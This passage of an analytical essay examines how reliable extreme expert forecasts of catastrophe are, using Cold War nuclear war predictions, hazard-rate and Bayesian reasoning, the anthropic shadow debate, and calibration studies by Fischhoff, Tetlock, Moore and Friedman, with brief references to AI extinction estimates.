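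Optimists are hard to find for several reasons. Richard Betts, another political scientist, observed that people who took an interest in proliferation tended to be "those inclined to be worried about it". Johnson's reassuring reports on China stayed inside the State Department, while Snow stated his certainty in print. People also have little reason to quote a prediction that there will probably be no war this year if none occurs. If war had broken out in 1962, historians would have collected the reassuring remarks instead, including Churchill's.

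The alarming statements also cluster in years of high tension. Mueller reports that an index of American magazines listed an average of 71 articles a year on nuclear weapons and disarmament between 1972 and 1978, and 665 in 1983. The danger from the weapons had not grown in proportion, but Reagan had taken office, talked openly about nuclear war in Europe and pressed ahead with new missiles there. A search for quotations will find many more from 1983 than from 1975, when experts wrote less and may have been calmer.

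Historians' general impressions roughly indicate how common these views were. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *A Dog That Didn’t Bark* (2020), many observers at the height of the Cold War thought nuclear war was probable, and some thought it was virtually inevitable. The historian John Lewis Gaddis went further and wrote that in 1950 no American official could have imagined that there would be no world war. This surely wasn't true of every official, but it suggests that Grew's view was common in government, at least for a time.

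American polls from the Cold War recorded the expectations of the public rather than those of experts. Pollsters regularly asked whether people expected another world war, and large percentages thought one would come within 25 years. Pollsters largely dropped the question after 1963, when people had become less worried, so there is least data for the years when the answers were probably most reassuring. Systematic collection of experts' political forecasts began only in the 1980s, with the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

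The closest thing to a fair sample of expert forecasts in Mueller's book is a survey from after the Cold War. In 2004 and 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked about 85 foreign policy experts how likely a nuclear explosion was somewhere in the world within ten years. Most expected terrorists to be responsible, so they plainly had an attack in mind, not a test like North Korea's in 2006. Their average answer was 29%. Allison's public estimate for America alone was above 50%, and Garwin's implied 89% for America and Europe. No attack came, so the experts' average gets a Brier penalty of 0.08, against at least 0.25 for Allison and 0.80 for Garwin. Although 29% is still high for a single decade, the famous forecasters were much more alarmed than the typical expert in the survey.

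## Does the absence of nuclear war show they were wrong?

A probability can be reasonable even if the predicted event doesn't happen. Someone who plays Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver has a one-in-six chance of dying, and a friend who tells him so is right even if he walks away unhurt. Likewise, a gambler who is certain that a coin will land heads is wrong to be certain, even if it does. To judge whether a probability was reasonable, one has to ask what the forecaster knew at the time and how much danger that evidence supported.

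The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against the view that it was nearly certain to happen very soon, but only weak evidence against the view that it was somewhat likely.

### The danger in each year

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the rate is h every year, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − h)^n.

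C. P. Snow was certain in 1960 that a nuclear bomb would go off within ten years. Suppose he meant a 99% chance. If the annual chance h was constant, then (1 − h)^10 = 0.01, so h is about 37%. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a bomb going off is 0.99^10, or about 90%, compared with 1% under Snow's rate. The ten quiet years that followed were therefore about 90 times likelier under the lower rate, and by Bayes' rule they shift the odds toward it by a factor of 90. Someone who thought both rates equally plausible in 1960 should have been about 99% sure of the lower one by 1970. Even someone who began 99% sure of Snow's rate should have been close to even odds by 1970, and only about 1% sure of it after a second quiet decade.

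A forecast of a 50% chance within ten years is much harder to discredit. It implies a hazard rate of 6.7% a year, and ten years without the event are only 1.8 times as likely at 1% a year as at 6.7%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end the decade only 64% sure of the lower one. Graham Allison's "more likely than not" for nuclear terrorism within ten years is a forecast of this kind, so the absence of an attack in the following decade is only weak evidence that it was a bad estimate.

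From August 1945 to the end of 2026 there have been 81 full years without nuclear war, and they test the lower rates too.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.016 |
| 37% | 0.01 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |

A 5% annual chance of nuclear war now looks implausible, because it would have given humanity only about a one in 64 chance of avoiding one until now. At 2% a year, the chance would have been about one in five, so the absence of nuclear war would not be surprising.

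Bunn (2026) also points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up. The chance of at least one nuclear war would be 8% over 81 years and 63% over a thousand years. Albert Einstein's belief that war was inevitable could have been right in this long-run sense, and 81 years without nuclear war would not refute it. But most people take "inevitable" to mean within their lifetime, and a yearly rate of 0.1% doesn't support that.

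These calculations all assume that the risk is the same every year, which is certainly wrong. In June 2026 Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, said that nuclear risks were rising although the number of warheads had fallen slightly, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. During the Cold War, much of the risk was probably concentrated in a few crises. Suppose four of the 81 years carried a 20% chance of war and the other 77 carried 0.1%. The chance of avoiding war in all 81 years is 0.8^4 × 0.999^77, or 38%, the same as with a constant annual risk of 1.2%. Anyone who gave a 20% chance of war in one of those four years would have been exactly right, but the absence of war would not show that.

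### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a rate from a short record, even one that contains no events. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no nuclear wars in 81 years, that gives 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year.

The rule starts by treating every yearly rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The years without nuclear war then make high rates much less likely, and 1.2% is the average rate after that adjustment. On these assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 0.06% and 3.6%, a more than fiftyfold range.

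The rule gives an 11% chance of nuclear war in the next ten years and a 50% chance in the next 81. The 81-year figure would be 62% if the annual rate were known to be 1.2%, but the rate is uncertain, and each further year without nuclear war would be a reason to lower the estimate of it.

Laplace's rule starts by assuming that in 1945 a 90% chance of nuclear war every year was as plausible as a 1% chance, which hardly anyone would accept if they thought about it. Statisticians often start instead from the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, and this halves the estimate from 1.2% to 0.6%. The choice of what to count matters as much. If Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as a nuclear war, there has been one in the 82 calendar years from 1945 to 2026, and the rule gives 2.4%. The rule also assumes that the years are independent and equally dangerous. Scoblic and Rosenberg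 object more fundamentally that there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides, and that conventional wars are too different to supply a base rate. Laplace's 1.2% is best read as the estimate of someone who knew how long the quiet period had lasted and nothing else about nuclear weapons.

### Was it luck?

Historians and strategists have other evidence, and they disagree about what it implies. Mueller holds that a major war was never close. In *Atomic Obsession* he argues that the leading countries would have been deterred from fighting each other even without the bomb, and that they had strong incentives to keep their crises under control. In his view, the United States spent trillions of dollars on nuclear weapons to deter a direct attack that nobody was planning. His earlier book, *Retreat from Doomsday*, argued that the memory of the Second World War was enough to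 keep the peace. If he is right, the hazard rate was far below 1% all along, and Snow's near-certainty was unreasonable when he stated it.

The U.S. Intellectual History Blog calls Mueller's claim about memory plausible but questions whether nuclear weapons made so little difference, and it lists luck among the likely reasons war did not come. Its account of the superpowers' behavior fits Mueller's case rather well. They fought through allies and clients and were careful not to fight each other directly, even in 1971, when they backed opposite sides in the war over Bangladesh.

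People who stress luck can point to times when that care seemed to be failing, such as the Cuban crisis in 1962, when John F. Kennedy put the chance of war at one in three or higher, and the Berlin crisis in 1961. According to Bunn, Kennedy's staff briefed him during the Berlin crisis on an option for a nuclear first strike, and he ordered an option that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war". Leaders who raise the risk on purpose, hoping the other side will back down, can misjudge how far they have raised it.

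Mueller's argument is strongest against the idea that either side wanted a war. It has less force against the risk of war by mistake, which the two best-known incidents of 1983 both involved. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books describes both. On the night of 26 September, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, Soviet satellites signalled one incoming American missile, then five. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to alert his superiors, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. He waited for ground radar to check, and it detected no missiles. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

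Six weeks later NATO ran Able Archer, its annual rehearsal for war in Europe, which had new features such as a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 soldiers and roles for heads of government. Soviet commanders began readying forces, including aircraft in East Germany. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's senior intelligence officer in Europe, advised against responding in kind, and tensions eased. His decision was "fortuitous, if ill-informed", according to a 1990 American intelligence review released publicly in 2015. Historians still dispute how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Simon Miles, drawing on archives from the former Eastern bloc, argued in 2020 that they never seriously expected an attack.

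Accidents with nuclear weapons are a third kind of evidence. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, concluded in a memo released in 2013 that one low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. If that switch had failed, people would now credit Snow with foresight.

### What a near miss adds

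Each near miss looks like strong evidence of danger, but counting more of them does not, alone, raise the estimated risk of nuclear war much. The yearly rate of war is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into war. Suppose there were ten near misses in 81 years, or about 0.12 a year. None led to war, so Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at 1/12, and the product is 1.0% a year. Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett, who study catastrophic risks, compiled a much longer list in 2018, with 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Using 60 makes near misses six times as frequent, but it cuts the estimated chance that each one leads to war to about a fifth, because none of the 60 did. The result is 1.2% a year, the same as the estimate from counting years without nuclear war.

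A near miss changes the estimate only if we can tell how close it came to war. If the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, and we expect a similar crisis every forty years, such crises alone create a risk of about 0.8% a year. The peaceful outcome in Cuba is no reason to reject the one-in-three figure, since a crisis with those odds would end without war two times in three.

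The chance that Petrov's alarm would have led to war with another officer on duty depends on three steps that never took place. That officer would have had to report the missiles, and the leadership would have had to believe the report and then order a launch before the radar could contradict it. If those steps had chances of 50%, 20% and 50%, the chance of war was 5%. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, thought that the leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. On his view, the last two figures are close to 100% and the total is close to 50%. The Claremont Review of Books essay quotes Blair and admits that nobody can know.

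Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about such an incident and draw opposite lessons. One may emphasize that the satellites raised a false alarm and the outcome then depended on an officer who ignored his orders. The other may point to the second, independent sensor and to the officer's training, from which he knew that an attack with five missiles made no sense. The switch at Goldsboro can likewise be seen as the last remaining safeguard or as a safety device that worked as intended. The analysts disagree about whether the remaining barrier was reliable or merely happened to hold once, and a single incident can't settle that.

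A long list of incidents favours the more relaxed reading. If each of the 60 incidents had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.9^60, or about one in 560, so most of them cannot have been that close. But it is quite possible that two or three were, and the case for luck requires only a handful of such incidents.

Today's specialists also disagree about what an incident means. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and superforecasters how they would revise their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe if a weapon exploded by accident before 2030. The median participant would not have changed the forecast. Others would have raised it, and roughly 15% would have lowered it because they thought such a shock might push governments to make the weapons safer.

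### Warnings that change the outcome

The people who warned of nuclear war wanted to be wrong. They can argue in their defence that their warnings may have prevented a war by leading governments to act.

This has probably happened to some extent. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, the Hotline, in 1963, after the Cuban crisis frightened them both. In November 1983, about half of the United States watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear strike on Kansas City. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Ronald Reagan later said that the film reinforced his dislike of nuclear weapons and led to the 1987 treaty that removed medium-range missiles from Europe.

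But warnings can explain Snow's error only if they cut the danger by a factor of ten or more almost at once. Suppose the true hazard rate in 1960 was 37% a year, as his certainty implies, and warnings immediately halved it. The chance of ten years without an explosion would still have been only 13%. The Hotline came in the third year of his ten, and at 37% a year there was already a 75% chance of an explosion within the first three years.

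Experts think present-day policy has much less power than that. Participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues judged six possible measures, including a secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states and a review of safeguards against accidental launch. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. These estimates are for the 2020s, and the first safety measures of the 1960s may have achieved more. Still, a good warning that halves the danger can excuse a forecast of 50% much more easily than one of 99%.

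A forecaster who gives an unconditional probability of war should already have allowed for the chance that people listen to the warning. Clement Attlee and Herman Kahn did not need to do this because their predictions were conditional.

Fear can also increase the danger. In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence ran a large operation to look for signs of an American first strike, so that the Kremlin could strike first if it chose to. This expectation of attack made a NATO exercise dangerous. Mueller similarly argues that the West's fear of proliferation led to policies that made some governments want the bomb more. Nobody has measured whether alarm prevented more danger than it created, so the mere existence of the warnings is a weak reason to revise the hazard rate in either direction.

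### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers also distrust the absence of nuclear war as evidence of safety, because anyone alive to study the past will find a history without human extinction, however dangerous their world was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the unobservable part of history the "anthropic shadow" and argue that it leads people to underestimate the risk of very destructive events.

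Ćirković and colleagues use a model in which P is the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period and Q is the probability that humanity survives it if it does. Take a thousand planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. A catastrophe happens on 500 of them, and people survive it on 50 of those, which leaves 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of the 550, or one in 11, have a catastrophe in their past. If the inhabitants used that frequency to estimate P, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record for events that nobody could survive.

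Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out half of the evidence. He agrees that, given that people have survived, the true rate of catastrophes is probably higher than their records show. But their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, because people on dangerous planets rarely survive long enough to estimate it. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

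In Thomas's example, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it never barks. Its silence suggests that there were few heads. But once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, someone who has already counted past eruptions learns nothing more about their rate from knowing that none of them was fatal.

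A fatal eruption, unlike a barking dog, removes the observer. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines a Martian, who would exist whatever happened on Earth, studying the same geological record. No part of Earth's history is hidden from her, so she can treat the frequency of eruptions like the frequency of heads in coin tosses. An Earthling can know everything she knows about the two planets. He also knows that he is the Earthling, but Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate.

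Thomas admits that his argument has a controversial premise, that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence conflict with this. But it is hard to reject his basic point that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that this evidence is not worthless just because they could not have had different evidence.

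For nuclear war the dispute hardly matters, because most people would survive most nuclear wars. If there had been one in 1962 or 1983, historians would almost certainly be writing about it today. Even under the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with natural hazards, the correction can never exceed 1/Q, where Q is the probability that humanity survives the event. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, the largest possible correction is a factor of 1.11, which would raise Laplace's 1.2% to 1.3%. The shadow could matter only for events that leave nobody alive, such as the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

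### Modern estimates

Since the Cold War, several groups have tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, assessments of this probability are "largely based on intuition" and range from zero to certainty. Formal estimates cover a narrower but still wide range.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, broke the problem into steps in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6% a year. He estimated that one in three of these would grow into a crisis on the scale of Cuba, that such a crisis would have a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this use would have a 10–50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war a year. The first two figures are based on history, but the last two are judgments,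 and they account for the whole range. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett used their 60 incidents to build a more detailed model with 14 routes to nuclear war, but they did not estimate its total probability.

The other main method is to ask people. Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts and superforecasters typically spent about nine hours on the questions. The researchers asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They also collected earlier surveys and converted the answers to yearly rates. One of these, by Senator Richard Lugar, had a median answer of 20% and an average of 29%. The yearly rates for the 2024 survey in the table were calculated the same way.

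| Forecasters | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
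| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 10% | 0.5% |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked about different events. A single bomb used in an attack would count in the 1997 and 2005 surveys but would probably not kill enough people to count in the later ones. Even within one group answering one question, though, estimates vary nearly as much. In 2024, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%.

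After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a team of professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%. Bunn reports that American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never got that far, so the fact that Putin did not use them is not evidence for or against that estimate.

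Two forecasts from those weeks can be compared step by step because both sides showed their working. The Samotsvety team, a group of skilled general forecasters, had put the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia in the next year at 0.8%. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear strategy, responded in his post with Rosenberg. He estimated a 5% chance of conventional war and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, which makes 1.25%. They disagreed more about whether an exchange, once begun, would reach London, which Samotsvety put at 18% and Scoblic at 65%. Whether leaders can control a nuclear war after the first explosion is one of the oldest disputes in strategy, and there has never been a case to learn from. That disagreement alone makes Scoblic's chance of a strike on London 3.6 times as high as Samotsvety's, and the smaller difference on the first question makes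 it more than five times as high.

The years without nuclear war do little to settle such differences. The highest yearly rate in the table, 2.2%, is more than forty times the lowest, 0.05%. If both had referred to the same event and had held since 1945, the chance of 81 years without it would be 16% at the higher rate and 96% at the lower, so the record would favour the lower rate by a factor of only six. Ten years without nuclear war were enough to favour a 1% rate over Snow's by a factor of 90. It would take about two centuries without the event to favour 0.05% over 2.2% as strongly.

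## How often are people wrong when almost certain?

Historical evidence can't establish how likely nuclear war or AI extinction is, but psychologists can test how well people judge extreme probabilities by asking them many questions with known answers. Since the 1970s, they have counted how often people are wrong when they say they are 99% sure. People who are almost certain are usually wrong much more often than they expect, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who is answering and what the question is.

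### Odds of a million to one

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Knowing with Certainty*, which reported a series of experiments with general-knowledge questions. In one experiment, participants chose which of two causes of death killed more Americans, for a series of pairs, and gave the odds that they were right. They could give any odds, and many gave very high ones.

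| Odds people gave | Probability this implies | How often they were right | Odds that would have fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 99% | 73% | about 3:1 |
| 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 81% | about 4:1 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 99.9999% | 90% | 9:1 |

People who give odds of a million to one should be wrong about once in a million answers, but these participants were wrong once in ten. They were right more often at a million to one than at a hundred to one, so the long odds carried some information. But from the first row to the last, the stated odds grow by a factor of 10,000, while the odds that would have matched the participants' accuracy grow by a factor of about three.

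To check whether participants had simply misunderstood odds, the researchers explained odds at some length to a new group before it started. That group was still wrong on about one in eight of the answers to which it gave odds of 100:1 or more. About 30% of its members gave odds above 50:1 that murder killed more people than suicide, when the reverse was true. Newspapers report murders far more often than suicides, so murders come to mind more easily, which probably made people think they knew the answer.

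To test whether people meant the odds they gave, the researchers offered them a bet that would have favoured anyone whose odds were right. Most accepted, although with error rates like these they could expect to lose.

Some psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer, have objected that laboratory quizzes exaggerate overconfidence because the tasks are artificial. Quiz writers like surprising answers, and sensible people are often confidently wrong about those. The objection is somewhat convincing for questions about causes of death, but less so for studies in which experts forecast events in their own field.

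### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known study of that kind grew out of arguments about the Soviet Union. Brand (2007), in *Ignore confident forecasters*, describes how Philip Tetlock watched political advisers during Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in the 1980s and the later collapse of the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. When events went against them, advisers on both sides found elaborate reasons why their predictions had not really failed. They could fit any outcome to what they already believed, so they could not learn from events.

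Tetlock therefore asked experts for numbers, which are harder to reinterpret afterwards. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on almost twenty years of this work. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, he analyzed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that for each question experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. At three ratings per question, the 82,361 predictions come to roughly 27,000 answers.

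About 15% of the outcomes the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they called a sure thing did not happen. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article in The Atlantic, gives matching figures and adds that neither years of experience nor access to classified information made any difference.

The ten-point scale makes these results look slightly worse than they are. An expert who saw a 4% chance had to choose between zero and 10%, and would have chosen zero without meaning that the event was impossible. But even if every zero meant 5% and every ten meant 95%, the events rated zero happened three times as often as the experts expected, and the sure things failed more than five times as often as expected.

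Overconfidence is milder across all forecasts. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, report from Tetlock's book that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts within an expert's own field, but only about 3 for short-term forecasts outside it. Most experts who give a P(doom) are making long-term forecasts within their own field. Detailed knowledge makes it easy to construct a convincing story about the future, and it seems to have raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

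The better forecasters differed from the worse more in how they thought than in how much they knew. Tetlock described two styles of thinking with labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many things, combine evidence from different sources and change their minds more readily. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that the hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Their lead was largest on long-term predictions, according to a passage of the Atlantic article reprinted by (Roughly) Daily.

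Hedgehogs make good television guests. In his New Yorker review of the book, quoted in the World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future*, Louis Menand wrote that an expert's accuracy had an inverse relationship to "self-confidence, renown, and, beyond a certain point, depth of knowledge". The public therefore tends to hear most from people with the worst records. The experts may not have noticed their poor records because, as Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert*, they routinely misremembered the probability they had given an event once it had happened.

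The review also popularized the claim that experts predict worse than monkeys throwing darts, which Tetlock has since disowned. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers "often exaggerated how poorly experts performed". The experts did struggle to beat well-informed people from other fields and a simple rule that things will keep changing at the usual rate. But the original study did not show that they were no better than chance. Their forecasts contained real information, and their main fault was overconfidence.

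### When confidence matches accuracy

Tetlock's results interested IARPA, an American government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. In 2011 it launched a forecasting tournament in which five research teams had to submit predictions every morning, according to The Atlantic. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Their team did so well that after two years IARPA stopped funding the other four.

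Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years of the project. Forecasters gave a probability to every possible answer, and the researchers took the highest as the person's confidence. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of about two percentage points (3% in the paper's summary). The gap was so small that the researchers compared these volunteers with weather forecasters, the standard example of good calibration.

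The volunteers did worse, though, when they were almost certain. They were right 90% of the time when they were 95% sure, and only 84% of the time when they were completely certain. Forecasts made with complete certainty were 7.8% of the total, and they were least accurate soon after a question opened, when most of the relevant events were still to come.

This 84% probably makes certainty look less reliable than it is in ordinary life. IARPA wanted difficult questions and left out any that it thought had a probability below 10% or above 90%. Certainty is seldom justified on questions chosen that way. A forecaster who is certain that the French president will still be alive next week is nearly always right, but IARPA would have left that question out.

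An hour of training before the first forecast cut overconfidence by more than half, and the effect lasted all year. Training reduced overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people who worked alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among those who worked in teams. How expert people felt on a question had little bearing on how accurate or well calibrated they were.

When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. Their work provides the right conditions for learning to give accurate probabilities, because they make the same kind of forecast every day and find out the next day whether they were right. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also get regular feedback, and the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists all three groups as showing little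 or no overconfidence.

The tournament data from Moore and colleagues give less support than one would expect to the idea that feedback makes people well calibrated, though the researchers suspect that it mattered. The volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience did no better than those with one. In *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, Moore recounts a study that asked American chief financial officers for ranges that should have contained the stock market's return 80% of the time. The ranges contained it less than a third of the time, even though finance executives can see share prices every day. But following the market is different from keeping score of one's own forecasts, and perhaps people need to know that someone will grade them.

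Intelligence analysts are an intermediate case, because they make forecasts for a living but on varied subjects and often without learning how accurate they were. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reviews the best studies of their work, which disagree. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that covered the Middle East and found the analysts systematically underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. The early judgments were quite overconfident, which fits the agencies' forecast in about 1958 that there would be 16 nuclear-armed states within ten years. Later judgments were better. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

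Friedman's own study is much larger, and its participants did much worse. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, all of them students at four defence colleges. They estimated the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Only 57% of the statements they called 90% likely were true, while 32% of those they called 10% likely were true. Two-thirds of the participants would have had a better Brier score if they had answered 50% to every question, and 96% would have improved their score by being less sure of every answer.

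The officials in Friedman's survey were answering quickly, on their own, and mostly about present facts. The Canadian analysts were writing forecasts for their government, on a region they covered every day. A profession that punishes bold mistakes can also teach people to hedge. Almost any trained group can thus end up on either side of perfect calibration, and one can't simply assume that an expert who gives a moderate probability is overconfident. Friedman also found that the officials improved after about two minutes of reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it. (Always answering 50% would still have beaten both groups, with 0.25.)

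Analysts can learn from feedback only if their forecasts are clear enough to score. Most published forecasts are not, as Lehner, Michelson and colleagues point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). One commercial forecast for 2006 gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of winning a seat, and another was that Iran would "likely" back down over its nuclear programme. Readers take "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%, and an analyst can remember "a fair chance" as a high or low probability depending on whether the event happened. To score such forecasts, Lehner and colleagues asked several readers what probability a document implied, then asked other people, who had not seen the document, whether the event had occurred. Someone could do the same for Christiano's "high risk" of an AI takeover.

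### Overconfidence or random error?

The psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that some of this overconfidence may be an illusion. Researchers who study calibration usually find that people are overconfident, while those who study how people revise their opinions usually find that they are too cautious. The three psychologists showed that random error in people's answers can produce both findings from the same data.

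Suppose a forecaster considers 300 events. A hundred have a 10% chance of happening, a hundred have a 50% chance and a hundred have a 90% chance. She judges every chance correctly but makes careless mistakes when reporting them. In each group, she reports the right number for 80 events and each of the other two numbers for 10.

Suppose a researcher tests her calibration on 100 events she called 90% likely. Eighty of them really had a 90% chance, ten had a 50% chance and ten had a 10% chance. About 72 + 5 + 1 = 78 of them should happen, fewer than the 90 she predicted, so she looks overconfident.

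Another researcher starts with the 100 events that really had a 90% chance and averages the forecaster's answers for them. The average is 0.8 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%, which is also 78%. Now the forecaster looks underconfident, because her average answer was below 90%. Both researchers calculated correctly, but she has no bias in either direction.

Random errors distort results most at the ends of the scale, because an answer of 100% can be too confident but not too cautious. If one in fifty of the answers given at a million to one is really a coin toss, about 1% of those answers will be wrong, 10,000 times the stated rate. But such answers can't plausibly explain all of the 1977 results, because a fifth of the million-to-one answers would have had to be coin tosses to produce an error rate of one in ten. Budescu and Wallsten themselves later looked for real bias after allowing for random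 error, and Moore and colleagues cite that work for the view that overconfidence "cannot be explained away so easily".

Anyone who hears an extreme probability knows what the forecaster said but not the true chance. If events she calls 90% likely happen 78% of the time, then 78% is the figure to use, whether the gap comes from a bias caused by vanity or random errors caused by carelessness. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next, because averaging many people's answers cancels out random errors but not a bias they all share.

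### An event decades away

Most of these studies concern things that people could check at once or within months. Questions in the Good Judgment tournament stayed open for 114 days on average. A small part of Tetlock's project covered much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 he asked two groups, of 13 and 34 people, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. When Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts in 2022, they found that specialists in proliferation had beaten the other participants on the nuclear questions, even at 25 years, but specialists in secession and border disputes had not done so on the border questions.

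Those forecasts also show how much an error rate depends on the questions. When the proliferation specialists thought a country more likely than not to become a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts). When they thought it less likely than not, they were wrong only 2% of the time (18 of 792). Only about 12% of the countries on the list became one within 25 years, so predicting that nothing would happen was usually safe. If Tetlock had included countries such as Iceland, the second error rate would have been even lower.

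Nobody knows the corresponding frequency for AI extinction. The rates in Tetlock's study came from elections, economic growth and similar matters, where governments often lose and growth often changes. So a critic of Eliezer Yudkowsky can't use the 27% of sure things that failed in that study to lower his 99.5% to 73%, and a critic of someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can't raise that estimate to 15%.

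Even so, a very extreme probability from an expert, high or low, is good evidence that the expert is very sure but poor evidence that the chance of error is really that small. Someone who says 99.5% is claiming that they would be wrong once in 200 times, and someone who says 0.01% is claiming that they would be wrong once in 10,000. None of the groups in these studies came close to either rate when they were nearly certain. In the 1977 experiments, people who gave odds of 10,000 to one or more were wrong at least one time in ten.

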